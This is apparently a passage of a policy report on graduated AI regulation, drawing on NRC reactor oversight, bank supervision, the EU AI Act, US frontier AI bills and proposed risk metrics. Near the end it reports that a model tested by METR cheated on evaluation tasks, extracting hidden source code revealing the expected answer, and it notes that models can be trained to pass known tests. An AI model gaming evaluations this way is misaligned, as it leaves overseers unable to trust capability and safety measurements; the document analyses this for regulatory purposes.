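
An agency that sets fixed triggers can therefore also loosen them. But because the NRC's triggers are written down, loosening them took a published proposal and a recorded vote, with written reasons from those who objected. When a supervisor simply becomes more lenient without changing a written rule, others have much less to object to.

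### What the scale rests on, and what AI lacks

The colours work partly because the NRC has decades of operating data. It has collected broadly the same measurements from the whole fleet since 2000 and has records of failed pumps, valves and generators from long before that. American reactors are also similar enough that experience at one is evidence about the others. Nearly all are large plants cooled by ordinary water, in two basic designs. And the NRC and the industry accept the same kind of model, probabilistic risk assessment, which traces how combinations of failures could lead to core damage and estimates how likely each combination is. Owners may argue about the inputs, but they rarely object to using the model.

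AI regulators have very little of this. Frontier developers replace their models within months, and a new model may do things that no earlier one could, so a good record with the old model is weak evidence about the new one. There have been few serious accidents to learn from. There is no accepted way to calculate how much a misuse filter that lets some harmful requests through adds to the yearly probability of a disaster, although researchers are trying to express AI risk in comparable units. Criminals who want to misuse a model also look for the weakest point in its safeguards, whereas a pump failure in a plant isn't deliberate.

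However, the NRC uses colours even where it can't rely much on the accident model. From 2015 to 2024 it issued 84 findings above Green, and 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. Staff in these areas depend more on set criteria, such as which protection failed and how badly, than on a calculated probability of core damage. Security is the closest of these areas to AI, because guards also face people who adapt. The NRC has decided that a Yellow security finding should get the same response as a Yellow pump finding, though no one has shown that the risks are equal. An AI regulator could start with criteria of this kind without waiting for a risk model.

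Tightening requirements step by step would still need reliable tests. The NRC has long tested security with mock attacks, much like the exercises in which outside testers try to get past an AI model's safeguards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners agreed in April 2026 to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028. Owners will run the drills while the NRC observes. A similar arrangement for AI would return much of the testing to the company whose self-assessment the regulator doubts.

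Inspectors also use judgement at the bottom of the scale, when they decide whether a problem is important enough to record. NRC regions once differed widely in how many Green findings they recorded, and the gap peaked in 2013. The agency retrained its inspectors in 2015 and the regions' numbers became more similar, but staff still consider the screening questions open to subjective interpretation.

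### Judgement at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Supervisors at the US Federal Reserve had noticed many of its weaknesses. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2022 supervisors lowered their rating of its management and began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank would promise to fix its weaknesses. They still had not issued it in March 2023, when depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

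In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, starts from this failure and asks whether supervisors can do what the public expects of them. He thinks they need discretion. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so the rules rely on stand-ins such as capital and liquidity. Outsiders can't easily see what is on a bank's balance sheet, and a line of business can grow quickly before anyone writes a rule for it. A supervisor with access to the bank's internal information can notice when the bank is complying with the rules but defeating their purpose.

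Tarullo objects that nobody has defined how safe supervisors should make banks. Without a standard, it is hard to say what supervisors should have done at a given moment, and hard for their superiors, Congress or the public to check whether they did it. Agencies respond by giving examiners more procedures to follow, which can discourage the judgement that justifies supervision and still burden banks with pointless demands. Tarullo notes that the failings at the three large American banks that collapsed in 2023 lasted for years, under appointees of both parties. He expects such lapses to recur unless the incentives change, though he does not treat three case studies as proof that supervision as a whole has failed.

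According to his history, the main legal remedy available to federal bank supervisors in the nineteenth century was to close the bank, which was so drastic that they often let breaches pass. Congress later added milder remedies, including orders to stop unsafe practices (1966) and wider powers to fine (1978). A regulator that could only ban an AI model outright would probably often let breaches pass for the same reason.

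### Fixed triggers or judgement?

The main argument for fixed triggers is that they make a regulator act. Supervisors who decide case by case can keep delaying while they wait for another report, especially when the firm is profitable and its managers promise to improve. At Silicon Valley Bank, a rule requiring a capital add-on for any serious warning left open for a year would have removed that choice. Firms also know in advance what the consequences of a failing will be, and two firms with the same failing get the same treatment.

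But a trigger only reacts to what it measures. A 1991 law requires American supervisors to restrict a bank as its capital ratio falls through set levels. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed, because its reported capital left out most of the losses on its bonds. Firms also learn to manage the number that sets off the trigger. This is a serious problem for AI, because a developer could train a model to do well on known tests without making it much safer. A regulator with discretion can respond to a danger that nobody listed in advance.

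The NRC's compromise seems the better model. Thresholds set the regulator's minimum response, but officials can go further if they record their reasons, and they still decide whether to shut a plant. An AI regulator would need to move faster, because Palo Verde spent years in the lower columns, and a frontier developer might replace its main model several times in that period.

The regulator could write the criteria before Developer D submits its risk report. It would rate a minor shortfall White, a material one Yellow, and a serious one Red. A shortfall would be material if outside testers regularly got past the filters. D could still dispute whether the testers' results met the criteria, but not what should follow if they did.

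The regulator would use the colour to decide how strict to be, but would still have to choose which measure to use. The NRC's usual response, more inspection, would not be enough for D's Yellow case, because inspectors could spend months studying the filters while criminals used the model.

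## What can governments order today when an AI developer's risk assessment is inadequate?

An AI regulator could adopt a scale of responses like the NRC's only if the law let it act at each step. As of December 2026, the European Commission comes closest to having that authority, because it can require a developer to strengthen a model's safeguards before a disaster is near. California and New York rely mainly on making developers publish their assessments and keep their promises. Several bills in Congress would give federal officials new powers over frontier developers, but none has become law. One of the main bills, the FRONTIER Act, would let officials restrict a model only after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

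### The European Commission

The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning roughly that the models' capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Article 55 requires the company to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies that follow the Act's code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time they put it on the market. The AI Office then has a company's self-assessment to review, much as a bank supervisor does.

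If the report seems too optimistic, four articles set out what can happen next.

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, with outside experts if it wishes, and the Commission can ask for access to the model and even its source code. The AI Office can do this when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk.
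- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it.
- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 only lets the Commission request measures, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, so in practice a request is an order. The Commission can request stronger safeguards once an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. That condition is demanding, but it does not require the harm to be imminent. A developer can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding, much as APRA accepted enforceable undertakings from Australian banks.

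In Developer D's material case, the AI Office could repeat the outside tests of the misuse filters. If the filters failed again, the Commission could require stronger ones or accept a binding promise from D to install them by a fixed date. In the serious case, the Commission could keep the model off the EU market. It has fewer options in the minor case, because a few gaps in D's evidence would hardly amount to a serious and substantiated concern, and its separate power to order compliance covers duties such as documentation and copyright but not the risk duties in Article 55. It could still ask D for more test results, and fine D if the testing was poor enough to breach Article 55.

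The Act therefore allows small steps but doesn't tie the strength of the response to the size of the shortfall. The fine is also a weak deterrent. For D, with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, about what it expects the new model to bring in over 22 days at $10 billion a year. The threat of losing the EU market probably matters more. The Act also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, though some of the dangers that worry regulators could arise at that stage.

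The Commission has been able to enforce these duties for only four months, since 2 August 2026. That is too short a time to know how long an evaluation takes, or how readily the Commission would go from asking questions to ordering changes.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. No official has to approve any of these documents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish a required document, doesn't follow its framework, or makes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

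A developer does not break this law by making an honest and reasonable mistake about its risks. D could release its model in California even in the serious case, as long as it had followed its own framework and had reasonable grounds for what it wrote. The law may encourage vague frameworks, because a developer that commits to more has more ways to break the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The law also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office's staff will work alongside people whose job is to review self-assessments,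 but they will not have a bank supervisor's power to demand more protection when an assessment falls short.

Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office groups the Illinois bill with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute.

### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed verifiers

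Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, which *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes as a 269-page draft that was later split into 11 bills.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The bill places more duties on larger developers and measures their size over the previous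 three years.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Who checks its account of its risks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | No outside checker; it publishes a report with each new model |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | An independent auditor checks every year whether it follows its own safety framework |
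| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | A licensed verifier judges at least every six months whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |

The auditor checks whether a developer has kept its promises, which is also the test under the California law. The verifier also judges whether those promises are good enough, as a bank supervisor does with a bank's self-assessment. Verifiers would be private organisations licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and their assessments would cover models the developer uses only internally.

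Safeguards count as adequate if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard can miss shortfalls. Suppose D's new model brings its users benefits worth $15 billion a year, and its expected catastrophic damage is $2 billion a year. The safeguards would pass even if D could prevent most of that damage by spending another $100 million on its filters. A supervisor who wanted D to make that improvement would also need to ask whether the extra protection was worth its cost.

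### When the verifier finds a gap

Suppose D's verifier concludes that the misuse filters are inadequate and recommends stronger ones. It sends its report to D and the Under Secretary at the same time. D has 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, D must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings along with the verifier's opinion, and publish the report with any sensitive parts removed.

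If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must report this within a week, and D has seven days to respond. These deadlines are short compared with the repairs at Palo Verde and ANZ, which took years.

But the section on verifiers doesn't expressly require D to carry out the recommendations. D would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it failed to respond, withheld records or misled the Under Secretary. If D replied on time that it disagreed and planned to do nothing, it would have met its duties as written. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether D had made the changes, but that would only produce another report.

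The bill provides for this outcome. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, but the verifier can keep the licence if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and can show that the developer's inaction caused the failure. A careful verifier would therefore keep its licence if D ignored its recommendation, but the public would still be at risk.

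The Under Secretary might get around the gap in two ways. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and could try to use them to make a verifier's recommendations binding. But this phrase appears in a list of rules about licensing verifiers, so D would probably challenge this use in court. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If those requirements were specific enough, a developer with a weak framework could face penalties of up to $1 million a day and a court order to comply. For D, $1 million a day is less than 4% of what the new model is expected to earn, so the court order would be the more serious threat.

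### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power, in Section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that reaches the same conclusion about a model would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Trahan's office describes two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilfully breaking one would be a crime. D would lose over a third of the new model's expected revenue at $10 million a day.

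An order could restrict particular users, purposes or means of access instead of banning the whole model, and the Secretary could make it apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. In D's case, an order might forbid anonymous customers to use the model for security work until the filters pass a test. Each order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Once the Secretary can act, the response is therefore fairly graduated and reversible.

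In D's material case, the damage would be serious but recoverable. If no single incident was likely to cause $1 billion of damage or injure more than 50 people, the case would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could not act under section 8, however long the weakness lasted.

### Would the government act too late?

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of independent verifiers, welcomed the bill. Its main request was for the government to have more tools to push companies to close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The criticism carries some weight because Fathom wants the bill's approach to succeed.

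Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises two other objections, that the bill would override state safeguards and that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel could also delay government action, since an employee may know about a weak safeguard months before a verifier finds it.

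Supporters' better answer to Fathom is that publicity could put pressure on D. Within a month, its customers and investors would be able to read that a licensed verifier thought its filters inadequate, and some of them would presumably object. Supporters could also cite Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves technical standards to verifiers, who can change their methods as AI changes. That is a good reason to let verifiers choose their own tests, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be free to disregard the results.

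The word "imminent" may also be less restrictive than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to be present, but the harm could still be some time away. In D's serious case, the Secretary could argue that the risk exists on the day of release, whether or not anyone is planning an attack. A court might reject this argument because it would give the word "imminent" very little effect.

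Fathom seems right about the material case. The simplest remedy would be to give section 8's partial restrictions a lower trigger. If a verifier found a safeguard inadequate and the developer did not fix it by a deadline, the Under Secretary could limit the model's riskiest uses until the developer did. No one would have to show that a catastrophe was near. The lower trigger would also need to cover serious harm below the $1 billion threshold, or it would still miss D's case.

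### The rival bills

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

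On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the July version would have barred states from adding their own obligations on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but the revision would allow more protective state laws. Under the revision, a state could still add the small corrective step that the federal bill leaves out.

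Two stronger proposals followed within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could then withhold approval until D had fixed its filters, without proving that a catastrophe was imminent. Withholding approval would be a powerful remedy for a material shortfall but a harsh one for a minor shortfall, because D would earn nothing from the model until it was approved.

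The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes further. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing them, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Because these requirements can be set at different levels, they resemble a capital add-on more than a ban does. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three, but object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, so for over a year the government would again have to rely mainly on halting models,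 a late and drastic measure.

The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, is narrower. It would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down the systems it covers, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026) in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*. Any regulator that might order a shutdown would want this requirement, because a developer without that ability couldn't comply. The requirement wouldn't fix a weak filter in a model that keeps running.

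For now, the federal government relies largely on developers' cooperation. A June 2026 executive order lets developers give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order rules out mandatory licensing. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests developers may not feel very free to refuse. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

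### Supervisors, an industry body or evaluators inside the company?

Most of these bills list specific powers and the conditions for using them. Peter Wills, a legal scholar, argues for something closer to bank supervision, in which officials see a company's unpublished information and have discretion over what to require of it. Supervisors could respond to a particular weakness without waiting for a rule that covers it. In D's minor case, a supervisor could tell D to repeat its tests with the newer tricks, and in the material case could insist on better filters first.

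This would fill the gap in the FRONTIER Act better than any fixed list, because AI developers change their products faster than legislatures change laws. But supervisors may not use such powers in time, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank, so the law would need to set a minimum response for each level of shortfall.

Another plan would create an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. It can also require an individual firm that holds customers' money to keep more capital than the general rules require, which is very close to a bank supervisor's add-on. When a firm's capital runs low, FINRA can stop it from expanding or make it shrink.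 An AI version would have no capital requirement to raise, but it could have FINRA's other powers, including the power to limit a firm's growth.

An industry body could pay well enough to hire people who understand frontier models, whom governments struggle to recruit. However, FINRA, the industry body for US brokers, oversees thousands of firms, none of which can easily control it, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. They would provide most of the AI body's money and expertise, and might agree to treat one another leniently. They could also punish a rival too harshly, since every other developer would gain customers if the body suspended it. A government agency would therefore have to be able to overrule the body when it was too lenient or too harsh.

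The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the developer releases them or uses them internally. These evaluators would depend less on what the company chose to show them, and might notice, before D wrote its report, that D had tested its filters only against well-known tricks. But the Act gives the power to correct weaknesses to CAISI and the Commerce Secretary. Without that power, an evaluator could only write a report, like a verifier under the FRONTIER Act.

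### Capture and arbitrary power

All these arrangements risk capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Evaluators who work in a company's offices for years may come to share its view of the risks, or hope for one of its much better-paid jobs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors may stay at one plant, but rotating evaluators would help less in AI because the industry has so few companies.

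Private verifiers face a more direct pressure, because the developer chooses which one to hire. If D can pick among several, the strictest may get no clients. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this through rules on conflicts of interest, the threat of losing a licence, and a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent. It also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under this bill, almost all of that accountability would depend on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences, and revoking one would be hard if only two or three verifiers could do the work.

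Civil liberties groups worry more about regulators who are too powerful. Samir Jain, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that an administration could use security as a pretext to block or handicap a model for political reasons. He had not yet seen the final executive order, but his concern applies at least as much to binding powers. The government has also used general powers against a developer, in its June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic. Vague laws that give regulators broad discretion make it harder to tell a real safety concern from a pretext.

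Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has strong protections against such abuse. The Secretary must explain each order in writing. If the government has published methods for assessing the danger, the Secretary must apply them before making a finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

Protections like these are appropriate when the government wants to take a model off the market. For a small correction, they might take longer than the correction itself, and officials might again ignore weaknesses because acting was too much trouble. If an AI regulator wanted D to retest or strengthen a filter, it could instead send D a draft decision, as the ECB does with add-ons, allow a few weeks for objections, and publish its reasons. It could keep the full hearing for orders that would suspend the model.

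## Can the gap in an AI developer's risk assessment be measured?

A regulator can often show that a developer's claim about its risks is wrong, and can probably sort shortfalls into a few broad grades, but it can't yet reliably measure the size of a shortfall. That makes the bank add-on hard to copy, because a supervisor who demands another 0.5 percentage points of capital needs a basis for that figure. APRA also relied on judgement when it set add-ons for weak governance, but it could express them in an established unit.

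Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) is probably the most explicit attempt to supply such a unit for AI. It proposes three metrics that would determine how strictly a developer must control a model, much as risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank must hold.

### Three metrics

The proposal covers models that developers use inside their own companies, for research, testing and production work. Mehta starts there because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and because few rules apply at that stage. He proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and sees released models as a natural second phase.

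The first metric, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is meant to approximate how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the model's training compute, in FLOP. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far, with unrestricted tools, long-running tasks and broad network access. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, and reflects how many other systems and users the model could affect compared with the most widely deployed model. A and R correspond to a bank's risk weights.

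The second metric, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours testers have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Each tester's hours are multiplied by one factor for independence from the developer and another for access to the model. The access factor is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's weights and internal workings, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those who can only send it requests at a high rate, and 0.2 for those with ordinary outside access. A model with few adjusted hours faces stricter controls because less is known about it.

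The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Testers give the model adversarial prompts and long tasks in unfamiliar conditions, and check whether it still refuses harmful requests, follows its policies and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta doesn't give a formula for combining these results.

### The worked example

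Mehta applies the metrics to "Model X", an invented model that about 400 researchers use inside a large AI company. Its training took 3×10^26 FLOP. Its autonomy is 0.70, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but can't put code into service by itself. Its reach is 0.15, which is low because only staff use it, though not close to zero because it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems. The best estimate is therefore

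3×10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15×10^25 weighted FLOP.

The autonomy weight could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85, and the reach weight from 0.10 to 0.25. Mehta uses the upper ends, which gives about 6.4×10^25. The strictest tier begins at 5×10^25, so Model X falls into it on this cautious figure but not on the best estimate. Mehta intends the method to treat companies more strictly when they disclose less, since less disclosure widens the ranges.

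Testers have spent 1,680 hours on Model X, but most of those hours count for little.

| Testers | Hours | Independence weight | Access weight | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X falls 412 short. Its robustness score is 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75, because it refuses fixed adversarial prompts consistently but becomes less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Four controls follow:

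- The model may write only to an approved list of outside destinations.
- It loses its write access to the software pipeline until an independent audit is complete.
- The company may not give it more users or more tools.
- Independent testers must evaluate it before the company can ask for a new rating, which also adds to its weighted hours.

Mehta calls all the thresholds illustrative, and the paper reports no experiments. The example shows how the arithmetic would work, but it is not evidence that a model scoring 6×10^25 is more dangerous than one scoring 3×10^25.

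### Why multiply?

Multiplying the factors makes sense if harm requires all three at once. A very capable model sealed off from everything can do little damage, but adding the factors would still give it a high score. However, multiplying gives a model with almost no reach a score near zero, even though a company can connect a sealed model to other systems in an afternoon. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for highly capable models and would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes.

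The formula also implies that ten times as much training compute with a tenth of the reach leaves the danger unchanged. There is no evidence that compute and reach offset each other at that rate, and the larger model might well find a way around limits that contained the smaller one.

Because autonomy is measured against the rest of the industry, Model X's score can fall without any change to Model X. If a competitor builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy falls from 0.70 to 0.35, its cautious score halves to about 3.2×10^25, and it leaves the strictest tier. Mehta presents this moving scale as an advantage, and it may be one for a regulator watching the whole industry, but it is a defect in a measure that is supposed to respond to one company's weaknesses.

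The example also doesn't quite support the claim about disclosure. Mehta writes that Model X lands in the strictest tier because the company disclosed only part of what its tools can do, which widened the range for autonomy. But with autonomy at its upper end and reach at its best estimate, the score is 3.8×10^25, below the threshold. With reach at its upper end and autonomy at its best estimate, the score is 5.25×10^25, above it. The company could disclose everything about the tools, have the model's autonomy confirmed at 0.70, and still be in the strictest tier. Choosing other numbers would easily fix this, but the example shows how hard it is to predict what such a formula will reward.

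The biggest problem with using compute-at-risk to measure the gap is that the score doesn't depend on whether the safeguards work. Suppose Developer D's new model has the same training compute and autonomy as Model X, and a reach of 0.8 because D is about to sell it to the public. Its score is about 1.7×10^26, more than three times the threshold for the strictest tier, whether D's shortfall is minor, material or serious.

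Weighted testing hours don't distinguish the three cases either, because they measure effort. An hour in which a tester breaks through D's filters counts as much as an hour in which a tester finds nothing, so D could have 5,000 weighted hours of evidence that its filters fail. As Mehta says, a well-tested model isn't always safer. Of the metrics, only the robustness score could distinguish the three cases, and it is the least precisely defined.

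### Who sets the weights, and how could a company game them?

The choice of weights can decide the result. If the regulator gave the company's own testers an independence weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, Model X would have 1,008 weighted hours and pass without more testing. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and doesn't derive the independence weights. Someone would have to choose both sets, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for high weights.

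Model X's owner could also meet the minimum cheaply with the weights as they are. To gain the missing 412 weighted hours, its own team would need about 1,370 more hours, less than a year's work for one person. At $300 an hour, that costs about $410,000, a very small expense for a frontier developer. Mehta suggests discounting hours that only repeat earlier tests, which would help if someone could identify those hours.

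The robustness score has the weakness of any known test, that a company can train its model to pass it.

Mehta considers gaming the most structurally important way the scheme could fail, and compares it to banks choosing favourable assumptions for their internal models. The Basel rules now limit what a bank can gain by this, because its modelled risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Mehta proposes using standard tables to assign autonomy and reach, publishing both the company's own score and the standardised one, and requiring outside audits with penalties for misreporting.

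Publishing both scores would show how much the developer and the regulator disagree about what the model can reach and do. If Model X's owner used the lowest plausible weights, 0.55 and 0.10, its score would be 1.65×10^25, and the regulator's would be almost four times as high. That gap would look like a bank's shortfall, but it wouldn't measure how much protection is missing, because nobody knows how many weighted FLOP a better misuse filter is worth.

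It also isn't clear how a larger gap would lead to a stricter response. Mehta says that riskier models should face proportionally larger requirements, but his example only compares each metric with a threshold. Robustness scores of 0.74 and 0.30 both fail the 0.75 minimum, and he gives no rule for treating the lower score more severely.

### Where the bank comparison breaks down

Mehta acknowledges that the analogy with banking has limits. Auditors can check whether a bank's accounts balance, but a model's capability doesn't appear in any accounts. Markets constantly reprice a bank's risk, and nobody does this for an AI developer. Supervisors also have less time to think, because AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters while credit cycles take years. And a central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but no institution could do anything comparable once a dangerous model has spread.

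He also raises the objection that his metrics are "estimates layered on estimates", which might look rigorous and give false assurance. He answers that they are meant for pilot exercises that could correct or disprove them. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but a regulator that had to decide about D now couldn't base its decision on untried metrics.

The most important difference may be that banks can also check many of their risk estimates against what happened. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) describes the rule for trading losses in force at the time. A bank's model estimated the loss that its trading portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time over ten days. The bank had to hold capital of roughly three times the average of its last 60 daily estimates. If the model's past predictions were poor, the regulator could raise the multiple from three to as much as four. A bank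 with an average estimate of €100 million could then need €400 million instead of €300 million.

An AI regulator would like almost exactly this, a requirement that grows with the measured error in the firm's self-assessment. It works because a trading desk makes or loses money every day, so a year provides about 250 tests of the model. But if D estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 1 in 1,000, a year without one gives the regulator almost no evidence about whether the true chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50.

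But some bank figures are also crude. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) tested a proposed formula for operational risk, which covers fraud, computer failures and weak controls. It simulated 1,000 years of losses and found that two banks with the same risk profile could get capital figures that differed by more than a factor of two. An AI metric could therefore be inexact and still be as good as some numbers that bank regulators have considered, but the uncertainty about AI is currently often much larger than a factor of two.

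### How well can testers measure capability?

Training compute is the easiest of Mehta's inputs to measure. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), developers probably already track their compute closely to control costs and plan ahead, and the main difficulty is likely to be sorting it by use.

Autonomy is much harder to measure. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives a model software tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

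In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measurement depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
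|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If a regulator based Mehta's autonomy weight on time horizons, a decision about scoring could change the weight more than any real difference between two models would. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead relied on informed judgement, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

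Error can come from a shortage of hard tasks as well as from cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little basis for an upper limit. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

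METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Regulators may therefore have to wait before AI can write their tests.

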